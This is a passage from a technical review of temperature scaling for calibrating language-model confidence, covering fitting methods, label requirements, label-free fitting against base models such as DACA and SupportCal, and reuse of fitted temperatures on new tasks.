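At the fitted temperature, each rival answer has a probability of 10% and is correct 10% of the time, so all four probabilities are calibrated. If the same rival were correct every time the model was wrong, the fitted temperature would still be 2.31, but that rival's probability of 10% would be far too low.

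### Matching average confidence to accuracy

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, instead choose the temperature at which average confidence on the calibration set equals accuracy. Raising the temperature always lowers average confidence, so exactly one temperature works as long as accuracy is better than chance. Bisection finds this temperature too. The method requires only a record of whether each top answer was right, while NLL also requires the correct option when the model was wrong.

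Both methods give 2.31 in the worked example, but they can disagree when questions differ. For example, half the questions might have a lead of 6 and an accuracy of 80%, and the other half a lead of 2 and an accuracy of 60%, making overall accuracy 70%.

| Method | T | Confidence, lead of 6 | Confidence, lead of 2 | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 1 | 99.3% | 71.1% | 85.2% |
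| Match the average | 1.82 | 90.0% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Minimise NLL | 2.14 | 84.7% | 45.9% | 65.3% |

No single temperature calibrates both groups. When the rivals are tied, the NLL slope weights each question's gap between confidence and accuracy by its lead, so the first group counts three times as much as the second. Minimising NLL therefore fits the first group more closely and leaves the model underconfident overall. Matching average confidence to average accuracy removes the overall error but leaves each group off by 10 points, in opposite directions.

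In practice, the choice between matching the average and fitting by NLL seems to matter little. Clarté and colleagues compared the two methods on eight combinations of image classifier and dataset. The temperatures differed most in a case where the NLL fit gave 2.14 and matching the average gave 2.28, which reduced ECE from 19.9% to 5.3% and 4.8% respectively. Matching the average gave an equal or lower ECE in all eight combinations, but the gap was never more than half a percentage point. It also consistently outperformed the NLL fit in a simplified mathematical model they studied.

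Neither method minimises the ECE directly, and a fit that improves the NLL can make the ECE worse. Laya was slightly underconfident on questions with three to five options and very overconfident on those with eleven or more. Khan and Misri fitted a single temperature of 2.43 to all the questions, which reduced the NLL of the confidences from 0.694 to 0.660 but raised the ECE from 7.3% to 17.3%. The ECE rose because Laya was already underconfident on most of the questions, and the fit lowered its confidence on them further. Using a separate temperature for each group, about 0.75 and about 4.20 for these two and others for two smaller groups, brought the ECE down to 3.9%.

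Part of that conflict came from Laya's existing settings, which had already divided the two groups' logits by 1.76 and 0.5. On the original logits, the groups would have needed temperatures of about 1.33 and 2.10, which are much closer together. A developer should therefore check whether a model's probabilities already include a temperature before fitting another.

### Which probabilities to fit

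For multiple-choice questions, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Releasing the Inner Jev*, apply the softmax to only the option letters instead of the whole vocabulary. With their usual chat prompt, this discards little probability at $T = 1$. The tuned version of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, puts 99.99% of its probability on the available letters, and the other three models they tested average at least 99.4%. The discarded probability can still be informative. On seven questions whose options did not fit, Gemma's most likely token was "None" or "NONE".

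The two methods can give very different results at higher temperatures. In the first section's example question, option A had a probability of 91.8%. Suppose the four letters together hold 99.99% of the probability, and the other 0.01% is spread evenly over 250,000 other tokens. At $T = 2.5$, the letters' share of the full vocabulary falls to about 3%. An even spread is the worst case, and the letters would lose less in a real model, but a temperature fitted over the letters can't be reused on the full vocabulary.

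For written answers, the developer has to decide which tokens to include. One option is to fit the temperature on every token of a set of reference responses. The program feeds the model each response, records the logits at every position, and treats the token that comes next in the response as the correct one. Nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong, and even a small dataset supplies many tokens. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* fits its temperatures this way on a standard dataset for supervised fine-tuning.

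Most of those tokens, however, carry no fact. In "The capital of Australia is Canberra", only the last word tests what the model knows about Australia. Suppose every token is a choice between four candidates, and the top logit is 4.5 above each of the others, which gives a confidence of 96.8%. The model is right on 70% of factual tokens and 96.8% of filler tokens, and there are nine filler tokens for each factual one. Because the filler is already calibrated, fitting on all the tokens gives only $T = 1.16$. This lowers confidence on the factual tokens to 94.1%, whereas fitting on those tokens alone would lower it to 70%.

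In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) see filler as a reason to prefer a global temperature to one predicted for each token. Per-token temperatures can lower the loss by fitting common words closely, whereas a global temperature has to suit the whole response. Using a global temperature may well limit overfitting, but as the example shows, filler can also pull it towards the wrong value. If the developer cares about the confidence of an answer, it is better to fit the temperature on the answer tokens.

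### How many labels are enough

In the worked example, the fitted confidence always equals the accuracy measured on the calibration set, so any error in measuring accuracy becomes an error in confidence. The table gives the range that would contain about 95% of fits if true accuracy were 70%.

| Labelled questions | Measured accuracy, and so fitted confidence | Fitted T |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% to 90% | 4.10 to 1.37 |
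| 100 | 61% to 79% | 2.91 to 1.86 |
| 1,000 | 67% to 73% | 2.48 to 2.16 |

Even twenty labels would usually help here, because the original confidence was 27 points too high. Fitting on so few would be much riskier for a model whose confidence was off by only 5 points.

Khan and Misri found a similar pattern on real predictions. They fitted a separate temperature to each of four groups of questions. The average ECE across the groups was 14.3% before scaling, 8.9% with just 10 labelled questions per group, and 7.8% with up to 320. Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an offset, did better from 40 questions per group onwards and reached 4.6%. The fitted temperatures were less certain than the ECEs suggest. Resampling the questions gave a 95% interval of 3.59 to 4.54 for a group of 270 questions and 0.20 to 0.88 for a group of 25. Another language model wrote and labelled all the questions,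 so the accuracy figures measure agreement with that model.

If there are too few labels to set some aside for testing, the developer can use cross-fitting, which means dividing the examples into five parts, fitting on four, scoring the fifth, and repeating until every part has been scored. For temperature scaling, Khan and Misri got almost the same average ECE this way (7.3%) as when they fitted and scored on the same questions (7.4%), because a method that fits only one number is unlikely to overfit much. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy, had an ECE of zero on the questions used to fit it and 10.8% under cross-fitting.

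Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, are more pessimistic about small labelled sets. When they fitted a separate temperature to each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, the average ECE of the tuned Gemma 3 12B fell from 23.68% to 9.75%, which is still substantial. Some of the remaining error may come from noisy temperature estimates, and some from the measurement itself, since even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero on a small sample.

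### When the calibration set has no errors

If the model gets every question in the calibration set right, fitting $T$ by minimising NLL fails. The correct option always has the highest logit, so lowering $T$ always lowers the NLL, and the search pushes $T$ towards zero and confidence towards 100%. Matching average confidence to accuracy fails in the same way.

A model is more likely to answer every question correctly when the labelled set is small. With 90% accuracy, it has about a one in eight chance of doing so on 20 questions. When there are only a few errors, one more or one fewer can change the fitted temperature substantially. With 20 questions and a lead of 4.5 on each, the fitted temperature is 1.37 for two errors, 1.11 for one, and zero for none.

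Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that a perfect score leaves the model unchanged. But the fit can then no longer correct a model that really is underconfident. Geuter and colleagues adopted the same rule because, for two models they had fine-tuned, many of the fitted temperatures were below 1, and using them lowered the models' scores on a new set of questions.

Another remedy is smoothing. *Rethinking Early Stopping* mixes the scaled probabilities with a small share of an even split:

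$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{n}{n+1}\,p_k(T) + \frac{1}{n+1}\cdot\frac{1}{K}$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration examples and $K$ the number of options. With 20 examples and four options, no answer can have a confidence above 96.4%. But after a perfect score, the near-zero temperature has already pushed every answer close to 100%, so smoothing gives nearly all of them that same 96.4%. It avoids absolute certainty without restoring the differences between easy and hard questions. Only more labelled examples, including some the model gets wrong, can supply that information.

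The opposite failure, which is rarer, occurs when the correct options' logits are on average no higher than those of all the options. The NLL then keeps falling as $T$ rises, and the best fit gives every option equal probability.

### Fitting more than one number

A temperature can't correct a bias towards one option, such as choosing A too often. Vector scaling can, because it fits a multiplier and an offset for each option. Matrix scaling can too, and it also lets each option's logit affect the others. With $K$ options, vector scaling fits $2K$ parameters and matrix scaling fits $K(K+1)$. For a four-option question, these are only 8 and 20 parameters, which a few hundred labels might support.

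With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, matrix scaling would need about 16.4 billion parameters, twice as many as an 8-billion-parameter language model, and vector scaling would need 256,000. Many tokens never appear as the correct answer in the calibration set, and lowering the offset for any of them always reduces the NLL. The fit therefore keeps lowering these offsets, much as it pushes $T$ to zero when there are no errors. If one of these tokens is later the correct answer, the model will give it almost no probability.

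Lamb and colleagues tested vector scaling at this size, under the name Platt scaling, on three tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and found that a single temperature worked better for judging confidence in the meaning of short answers. Vector scaling may add little even with far fewer classes. When Guo and colleagues used it on image classifiers, the fitted multipliers were nearly all the same, which made it almost equivalent to a single temperature.

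A more careful fit can make the extra parameters useful. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) first fit a temperature, then add offsets, separate multipliers and interactions between classes, with a penalty on each. The penalties weaken as the calibration set grows, so the method stays close to temperature scaling when labels are scarce. They also show that even a simple classifier on bell-shaped data can need a correction that includes the squares of the logits, which neither temperature scaling nor matrix scaling can supply. This approach is worth trying for option letters, but it doesn't solve the problem of unseen tokens in a full vocabulary.

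### Temperatures fitted to recent models

Geuter and colleagues fitted temperatures by minimising negative log-likelihood (NLL) on 3,884 held-out questions, using a separate temperature for each question type. Each cell below gives the temperature for multiple-choice questions, then the one for yes-or-no questions.

| Model | Tuned, chat prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Base, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
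| Gemma 4 31B | 5.96, 7.24 | 4.24, 5.68 | 0.81, 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 3.84, 4.67 | 2.73, 3.32 | 0.63, 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.38, 1.31 | 0.85, 0.66 | 1.13, 1.13 |

The tuned Gemma models need temperatures far above the 2.5 that worked for Anthropic's model in 2022, while their base models need little correction or a temperature slightly below 1. For Qwen3.5-4B with the plain prompt, the base version is instead overconfident and the tuned version needs a temperature below 1. The larger tuned Qwen3.6-27B needs 1.38 for multiple-choice questions with the chat prompt. Changing only the prompt can change whether a model needs a temperature above or below 1.

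Fitted temperatures also vary widely, from 0.33 to 4.22, across 21 public systems built to choose between options, most of them fine-tuned for that purpose. Several of these systems need values below 1 for every question type.

A higher fitted temperature doesn't necessarily mean a more overconfident model. With the plain prompt, the tuned Gemma 4 12B's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23.4 points, compared with 14.7 points for the 31B model, but the 31B model needed higher temperatures. Once confidence is close to 100%, a bigger lead barely raises it but still increases the temperature needed to correct it. In the worked example, doubling the lead to 9 would raise confidence only from 96.8% to 99.96%, but would double the fitted temperature to 4.63.

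In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) also found differences between model families. They asked models whether one variable directly causes another, then rescaled the stored logits for "Yes" and "No" at several temperatures. As the temperature rose, calibration improved for the tuned Gemma 4 31B but changed less for Qwen2.5-72B.

The temperatures that Geuter and colleagues fitted for Gemma 4 31B clearly improved its calibration overall. On hard multiple-choice questions from their separate test set, the calibration scores they report correspond to a fall in ECE from 20.7% to 8.0%. But the same temperatures also lowered the model's confidence in answers that needed no correction. On a set of questions about negation, scaling reduced its combined score for accuracy and calibration from a perfect 100 to 94.3.

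## Fitting one temperature without labels

Labelling questions is the expensive part of the usual fit, especially in fields such as medicine, where only experts can mark the answers. A developer who also has the base model can avoid most of that expense. Models are often well calibrated before preference tuning, so the base model's probabilities can replace the labels. The developer runs both models on the same unlabelled questions and picks the temperature that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

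### Matching the base model's probabilities

Let $p_{ik}$ be the base model's probability for option $k$ on question $i$, and $q_{ik}(T)$ the tuned model's probability after dividing its logits $z_{ik}$ by $T$. The fit minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\sum_k p_{ik}\log\frac{p_{ik}}{q_{ik}(T)}$$

Only the part containing $-\sum_k p_{ik}\log q_{ik}(T)$ depends on the temperature. This is the NLL with the base model's probabilities in place of the correct answer. If the base model gives A 70% and B 30%, the question counts as 0.7 of a question whose answer is A and 0.3 of one whose answer is B. In terms of $s = 1/T$, the slope is

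$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_s[z_i] - \sum_k p_{ik}\,z_{ik}\Bigr)$$

which is the earlier formula with the correct option's logit replaced by an average over the base model's probabilities. The curve still has a single valley, and bisection still finds the bottom.

A probability carries more information than a label of right or wrong. In the earlier worked example, the tuned model's top logit leads each of three rivals by 4.5, and its accuracy is 70%. If the base model gives the same answer 70% and each rival 10%, a single unlabelled question is enough to find the correct temperature of 2.31. With five labelled questions, the tuned model would answer all five correctly about one time in six, and fitting to those labels would then push $T$ to zero. However, the tuned model inherits the base model's errors, so if the base model's probabilities are 5 points too high, the fitted confidence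 will be too.

The developer needs the base model only during fitting. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) contrasts this with two simpler methods. One replaces the tuned model's confidence with the base model's, and the other averages the two, so both have to run the base model on every new question.

### Five questions per task

He et al. tried the KL fit on Llama-2-Chat 70B, assuming that a developer has only five example questions per task. They put the questions in all 120 possible orders and fitted the temperature on the last question in each prompt, which followed the other four and their answers. Those worked examples resolve the uncertainty about answer format that otherwise makes a base model look underconfident. The method therefore uses some labels, although the fit never checks whether the tuned model's answer is correct.

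They compared it with an ordinary NLL fit on the five labelled questions and with the constant temperature of 2.5 from Kadavath and colleagues. A fourth method, kernel density estimation, replaces each confidence with the share of correct answers among examples of similar confidence, giving the closest examples the most weight. These are the results on the 57 subjects of MMLU:

| Method | Average ECE | Subjects with a higher ECE than before |
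|---|---|---|
| No correction | 17.4% | |
| NLL fit on five labels | 15.0% | 23 |
| Kernel density estimation | 23.2% | 39 |
| Constant T = 2.5 | 11.2% | 15 |
| KL fit to the base model | 9.6% | 8 |

The constant temperature, which needs no data, achieved most of the improvement. The KL fit has the advantage of adapting to the task. Its temperatures ranged from 1.25 on OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, to 3.62 on CivilComments, where the model judges whether a comment is toxic. It was the only method that improved on the uncorrected model in all seven tasks.

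It still made calibration much worse in some subjects, raising the ECE from 8.6% to 19.0% in high-school biology and from 7.2% to 15.0% in jurisprudence. Five questions may have been a poor sample of those subjects, but the KL fit also has a systematic weakness.

### Why disagreements raise the temperature

The base model's confidence estimates how often its own answers are right. When the tuned model chooses a different answer, the KL fit relies on the base model's probability for that answer, which can be far too low even if the base model is calibrated.

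Suppose the two models answer 100 four-option questions, and the tuned model's top logit leads each rival by 4.5 on all of them.

| | 70 agreements | 30 disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's confidence in its own answer | 80% | 40% |
| Base model's accuracy | 80% | 40% |
| Base model's probability for the tuned model's answer | 80% | 20% |
| Tuned model's accuracy | 80% | 50% |

The base model is calibrated in both columns, but on the disagreements it assigns the tuned model's answers a probability of 20%, although half of them are right. Over all 100 questions, its average probability for the tuned model's answer is 62%, so the KL fit gives $T = 2.83$, which sets the tuned model's confidence to 62%. The tuned model's accuracy is 71%, so the correct temperature is 2.26.

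This kind of underconfidence is likely whenever tuning improves accuracy, as it did in all six pairs of models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested.

Luo and colleagues found that the KL fit left 01.AI's open model Yi-1.5-9B-Chat clearly underconfident on two MMLU subjects. They also proved that a gap between average confidence and accuracy remains even if the tuned model copies a perfectly calibrated base model's confidence on every question. This gap equals the share of questions on which the models disagree times the difference between their accuracies on those questions. In the example above, that is 30% of 10 points, or 3 points. The KL fit leaves a 9-point gap because it compares the models option by option, so on disagreements it pulls the tuned model's confidence towards 20% instead of 40%.

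### Fitting only on agreements

To fix this, Luo and colleagues drop every question on which the two models choose different answers and minimise the KL divergence on the rest. They call the method disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA) and presented it at NeurIPS in 2025.

Dropping the disagreements introduces its own errors. In the example, DACA gives $T = 1.81$ and a confidence of 80%, which is 9 points too high, because the questions it keeps are easier. An opposite error can offset this, because an answer is more likely to be right when a second model also gives it. Suppose a base model gives 100 answers with 60% confidence and 60 are correct. If the tuned model agrees with 70 of them, 54 of those 70 might be correct, or 77%. DACA would still fit the tuned model's confidence to 60% on them. Whether the tuned model ends up overconfident or underconfident depends on which error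 is larger.

In practice, DACA calibrates nearly as well as ordinary temperature scaling with labels. The table shows the ECE of several tuned models on MMLU, MedMCQA (medical entrance exam questions) and MathQA (math word problems).

| Tuned model | Test | No correction | DACA | Labelled fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU | 23.68% | 8.60% | 9.75% |
| Llama 3 8B | MMLU | 17.81% | 9.49% | 8.34% |
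| Llama 3 70B | MedMCQA | 19.81% | 3.46% | 3.64% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MathQA | 32.85% | 2.80% | 5.22% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MathQA | 15.19% | 7.49% | 3.02% |

Labels gave the lower ECE for at least six of the eleven models, even though the labelled fits on MMLU had few questions per subject. The Gemma result therefore doesn't show that using a base model works better than using labels. For Qwen2.5-14B, DACA had the lower ECE but a slightly worse Brier score, 0.220 against 0.213. On the mathematics-trained Qwen model, fitting with labels clearly worked better.

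DACA also worked after different kinds of tuning. Luo and colleagues tested it on Tülu 3, a tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using the models its developers released after each of three successive stages. On MedMCQA, DACA reduced the ECE from 14.9% to 4.6% after supervised fine-tuning, from 25.1% to 5.4% after DPO, and from 25.2% to 6.0% after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

The reference can be a base model other than the tuned model's own. OpenAI has not released the base model of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used three small open base models instead. GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA was 21.23% before scaling.

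| Reference model | Reference's own ECE | GPT-4o's ECE after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 9.45% | 7.98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.99% | 7.82% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.42% | 6.99% |

Better-calibrated reference models gave slightly better results. The three models only provide an estimate of how hard the questions are, and that is apparently enough to remove about two thirds of the error. The method can't be reversing GPT-4o's tuning here, because GPT-4o wasn't tuned from any of them.

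### When the best temperature is infinite

Luo and colleagues justify dropping disagreements with a stronger claim, Proposition 3.3. It states that if a question has $K$ options and the base model gives the tuned model's top answer a probability below $1/K$, the KL divergence for that question is lowest at an infinite temperature.

The proof in the preprint's appendix doesn't establish this. It shows that the cross-entropy grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero and tends to $\log K$ as $T$ grows, then assumes that it decreases all the way between. But the cross-entropy could instead fall below $\log K$ at some finite temperature and then rise back toward $\log K$.

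The slope at $s = 0$, which corresponds to infinite temperature, settles the matter. All options are equally likely there, so $\mathbb{E}_s[z]$ is the plain average of the logits. Because the curve is convex in $s$, its minimum lies at $s = 0$ exactly when the slope there is zero or positive, which means

$$\sum_k p_k z_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k$$

The best temperature is infinite if the average of the tuned model's logits, weighted by the base model's probabilities, is no higher than their unweighted average. *SupportCal*, by a different team (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), proves the same condition for a set of questions, with each question's two averages weighted by that question's importance in the fit.

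For some questions the published condition is sufficient. If all the rivals have the same logit, the left side minus the right side equals the top answer's lead times $(p_{\text{top}} - 1/K)$, which is negative whenever $p_{\text{top}}$ is below $1/K$. Questions with two options always fit this pattern. With more options and unequal rivals, the claim can fail:

| Option | Tuned logit | Base probability | Tuned probability, T = 1 | Tuned probability, T = 0.86 |
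|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| B | 2.9 | 0.78 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The best temperature is about 0.86, which makes the tuned model slightly *more* confident. The proposition instead predicts an infinite temperature, since the models disagree and the base model gives A less than 25%. The best temperature is finite because the average logit under the base model's probabilities is 2.86, well above the plain average of 1.48. The cross-entropy is 0.83 at the best temperature, compared with 1.39 at infinite temperature. Changing the temperature can do little about the near-tie between A and B, but lowering it reduces the excess probability on C and D.

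In all three of their datasets, Luo, Lin and colleagues found both disagreements that favour an infinite temperature and disagreements that favour a finite one. Disagreements still tend to raise the fitted temperature, but the proposition's failure weakens the case for discarding all of them.

### Giving disagreements partial weight

Discarding disagreements can also remove a lot of data. Luo, Lin and colleagues report that the median disagreement rate between tuned models and their base models was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA. As they gradually added the questions the models disagreed on back into the fit at full weight, the average ECE fell, was lowest with about 40% to 60% of them included, and then rose. This suggests that, on average, DACA's temperatures were somewhat too low and the temperatures fitted on all the questions were too high.

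SupportCal keeps the weight of each agreement at 1 and gives each disagreement a weight between 0 and 1. The disagreement weight is the product of two numbers. The first is the base model's probability for the tuned model's answer, divided by its probability for its own top answer. In the 100-question example, this is 20/40, or 0.5. The second is the average of the same ratio over a few other base models of similar size. If that average is 0.6, each disagreement gets a weight of 0.3. The 30 disagreements then count as 9 questions, and the fit gives $T = 2.14$ and a confidence of 73%, close to the true accuracy of 71%.

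The second number protects against cases where the base model spreads its probability widely because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Without it, the method sometimes did worse than DACA. For Qwen2.5-14B on MathQA, the ECE was 8.4% with the first number alone, 6.1% with DACA and 6.1% with the full method. However, the extra models don't provide an unbiased check on the tuned model's answers, because SupportCal picks the combination that gives those answers the most support.

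| Average ECE | No correction | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA, 12 models | 31.9% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| MathQA, 7 models | 26.4% | 7.8% | 5.7% |

SupportCal beat DACA on every model in both sets when it used two extra base models for MedMCQA and one for MathQA. The gain varied a lot. ECE fell from 9.2% to 2.9% for Gemma 3 4B on MedMCQA, but only from 7.5% to 7.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on MathQA. On a third task, judging the sentiment of tweets, average ECE fell from 16.6% to 15.1%, which is still poor.

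Luo, Lin and colleagues did not fit a temperature on labelled data, so their results don't show how much of the remaining error a better temperature could remove. They also tested a method that needs neither labels nor a base model, which asks each question several times with the options in a different order and combines the predictions. On MathQA, it gave Llama 3 8B an ECE of 1.8%, compared with 6.1% for SupportCal, which suggests that some of the error comes from the order of the options. However, it did much worse than SupportCal for most models on MedMCQA, and it needs several runs for every new question.

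### Is the base model a good reference for reasoning?

All of these methods assume that the base model is calibrated on the questions being asked. There is good evidence for this when the model answers immediately. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models, even those with under a billion parameters, were well calibrated in nearly all such tests. But when the same models reasoned step by step before answering mathematics questions, they became underconfident.

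Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found a larger failure in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. They took five of these models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and had each write answers to questions from two mathematics datasets and three factual ones. They then fed each response to the corresponding base model and used the probabilities it gave to the tokens as the confidence. (Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, also use the base model's confidence directly, without fitting a temperature.)

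For comparison, Zollo and colleagues measured self-consistency, the share of 100 other responses from the tuned model that reached the same answer. The table gives the range across the five models. The calibration error in the table is a variant of ECE that gives more weight to large gaps between confidence and accuracy. The ranking score is the chance that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one, so assigning confidence at random would score 0.5 on average.

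| Source of confidence | Calibration error | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, answer only | 0.41 to 0.66 | 0.46 to 0.51 |
| Base model, reasoning and answer | 0.22 to 0.33 | 0.34 to 0.43 |
| Self-consistency | 0.08 to 0.14 | 0.81 to 0.85 |

The ranking scores are more worrying than the calibration errors because, with the reasoning included, the base models tended to give incorrect responses higher confidence than correct ones. The base models beat self-consistency only on calibration error for WebQuestions, a set of factual questions, with 0.14 against 0.20. Self-consistency still had the better Brier score on that dataset and ranked answers far better.

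On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the tuned models were right 81% to 95% of the time, but the calibration error of the base models' confidence was 0.40 when they were given the reasoning and 0.81 when they weren't. With such high accuracy, these errors must be mostly underconfidence. A base model given only the final answer has to assign a probability to the result of a calculation it hasn't done. If it is also given the reasoning, its average token probability mostly reflects how predictable the wording is, and a long chain of reasoning from a tuned model may be unlike anything in the base model's training data.

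This doesn't refute the multiple-choice results, because Zollo and colleagues did not fit a temperature to the base model's probabilities or restrict the comparison to answers on which the models agreed. One of their five models, Qwen3-8B, also appears in the multiple-choice studies, where the base model was a useful reference. DACA cut the model's ECE on MMLU from 16.4% to 8.4%, and SupportCal cut it on MedMCQA from 27.1% to 4.6%. The results differ because of how the model answers. When both models pick a letter immediately, they face the same task with similar knowledge. But if the tuned model works through the problem first, the base model's immediate probabilities describe a harder task, and a temperature that matched them would probably make the tuned model underconfident.

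For reasoning models, agreement between a model's own responses can replace the base model as a source of labels. Zollo and colleagues sampled two responses to each unlabelled question and recorded only whether the answers matched. They used isotonic regression to predict the rate of matching from the model's average token probability. Over 36 combinations of model and dataset, this reduced the average ECE from 19.7% to 6.9%, compared with 5.1% for a version trained on correctness labels. Fitting a temperature to the same matches worked significantly less well. Agreement is also a poor substitute for correctness when a model repeats the same mistake, because its wrong answers then match.

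## Using a fitted temperature on a new task

Developers often want to reuse a temperature fitted on one set of questions for another set. Whether this works depends on how the model's accuracy and logits differ between the two sets. Reuse usually helps if the model is heavily overconfident on both, but it can make calibration worse if the model was already nearly calibrated on the new set.

### The same logits on easier and harder questions

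In the earlier worked example, the model's top logit is 4.5 higher than each of the other three, its accuracy is 70%, and the fitted temperature is 2.31. Suppose the model produces the same logits on two other tasks but gets 50% of the questions right on one and 90% on the other.

| Accuracy | Temperature needed | Error at T = 1 | Error at T = 2.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.10 | 47 points too confident | 20 points too confident |
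| 70% | 2.31 | 27 points too confident | none |
| 90% | 1.37 | 7 points too confident | 20 points underconfident |

The reused temperature removes more than half of the error on the harder task, but on the easier task it turns slight overconfidence into much larger underconfidence.

Average confidence is 96.8% without scaling and 70% with it, so reusing the fitted temperature brings average confidence closer to accuracy whenever accuracy on the new task is below the midpoint, 83.4%. Reuse improves NLL, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, up to an accuracy of about 87%. A developer can compute both average confidences without labels, and then needs only a rough estimate of the new task's accuracy to decide whether to reuse the temperature.

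### When the logits change too

A new task can instead have the same accuracy but different leads. If accuracy stays at 70% and the lead halves to 2.25, the model needs a temperature of only 1.16, and reusing 2.31 lowers its confidence to 47%. If the lead doubles to 9, reusing 2.31 leaves its confidence at 94%. The different temperatures for Gemma 4's chat and plain prompts suggest that a new prompt alone can cause such a change.

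Changes in accuracy and in leads can also cancel out. In the example, 2.31 would still be right if the lead were 2.54 on the task with 50% accuracy and 7.62 on the one with 90%. In general, with tied rivals, a temperature carries over perfectly when the lead equals $T$ times the log odds of the top answer over each rival, so the lead has to shrink accordingly as the questions get harder. Such cancellation may be why a single temperature of 2.5 worked on all three of Kadavath and colleagues' evaluations.

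Leads shrink on harder questions, but often not by enough. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 decision models, which are language models fine-tuned to return a probability for each option, on the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Outside English, accuracy fell by 3.5 points on average and confidence by only 1.8. In Tamil, accuracy fell by 7.8 points and confidence by 5.0. A temperature that calibrated these models on the English questions would therefore leave them somewhat overconfident on the translations.

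The kind of token can also change. If a developer fits the temperature on every token of a set of written responses and then uses it on answer letters, the temperature can be much too close to 1, as in the earlier filler example.

### From written responses to answer letters

Jin, Wang and colleagues tested this kind of transfer in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*. They fitted one temperature for each of four preference-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 instructions with written responses. They then applied each model's temperature to four-option questions drawn from MMLU, MedMCQA and two sets of school science questions. For comparison, they also fitted temperatures on 1,000 questions of the same kind as the test questions.

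In both cases they used half of the calibration data to search for the temperature between 0.1 and 10 with the lowest NLL, and the other half to evaluate the result. The paper doesn't specify which tokens of the Alpaca responses they included, but the usual choice would be all of them.

| Model | T from Alpaca | T from similar questions | ECE, no scaling | ECE, Alpaca T | ECE, T from similar questions |
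|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tülu 8B | 0.53 | 2.18 | 17.8% | 25.1% | 2.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.85 | 1.42 | 5.8% | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1.48 | 1.98 | 11.2% | 6.1% | 5.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.00 | 6.44 | 33.5% | 27.4% | 5.6% |

Every temperature fitted on Alpaca was too low for the exam questions. OLMo-2's ECE was still almost as good as with the temperature fitted on similar questions. Mistral needed a temperature more than three times as high, so most of its overconfidence remained. The Llama and Vicuna temperatures were below 1, which made these already overconfident models more confident.

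Dilution by filler can't explain a temperature below 1, because calibrated filler tokens would only pull the temperature towards 1. These two models must have been underconfident on the Alpaca text as a whole, meaning that the correct tokens had higher logits on average than the models' probabilities implied. A model can therefore be underconfident about the next word of a response and overconfident about an exam answer.

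Geuter and colleagues adopted a rule of never using a temperature below 1, which would have prevented both failures. Llama and Vicuna would have stayed at 17.8% and 5.8%, and OLMo-2 and Mistral would have kept their improvements.

Jin and colleagues conclude that a temperature fitted in one domain doesn't generalise to others. Their multiple-choice test doesn't quite establish that, because it changed the subject matter, the format and probably the kind of token at once. In a second test, they trained on one set of factual questions (PopQA) and tested on another (TriviaQA), with written answers in both. Because the format stayed the same, this would have been a cleaner test of a reused temperature, but they left temperature scaling out of the comparison.

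### Training the model to need less correction

Jin and colleagues propose changing the model itself, with a method they call CALM. It replaces the single temperature with a multiplier $d_v$ and a shift $l_v$ for every token $v$ in the vocabulary:

$$p_v = \frac{e^{d_v z_v + l_v}}{\sum_u e^{d_u z_u + l_u}}$$

The multiplier is the inverse of a temperature. Each vocabulary item has its own multiplier, so the letter A has the same one wherever it appears, whereas a token-adaptive temperature depends on the position in the text.

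CALM adjusts the multipliers and shifts together with the model's weights. It chooses the weights to minimise the NLL on training examples. It chooses the multipliers and shifts to maximise the average entropy of the predictions on held-out inputs, which need no labels, while requiring that the weights still minimise the training NLL.

Solving this exactly would take far too much computation, so CALM approximates it. At each step the program copies the model, trains the copy for 20 short steps with the multipliers and shifts fixed, and uses the copy's loss to estimate how low the loss could go. It then moves the multipliers, shifts and weights in the direction that raises entropy. If that direction doesn't also lower the loss fast enough, the program adds a correction that does.

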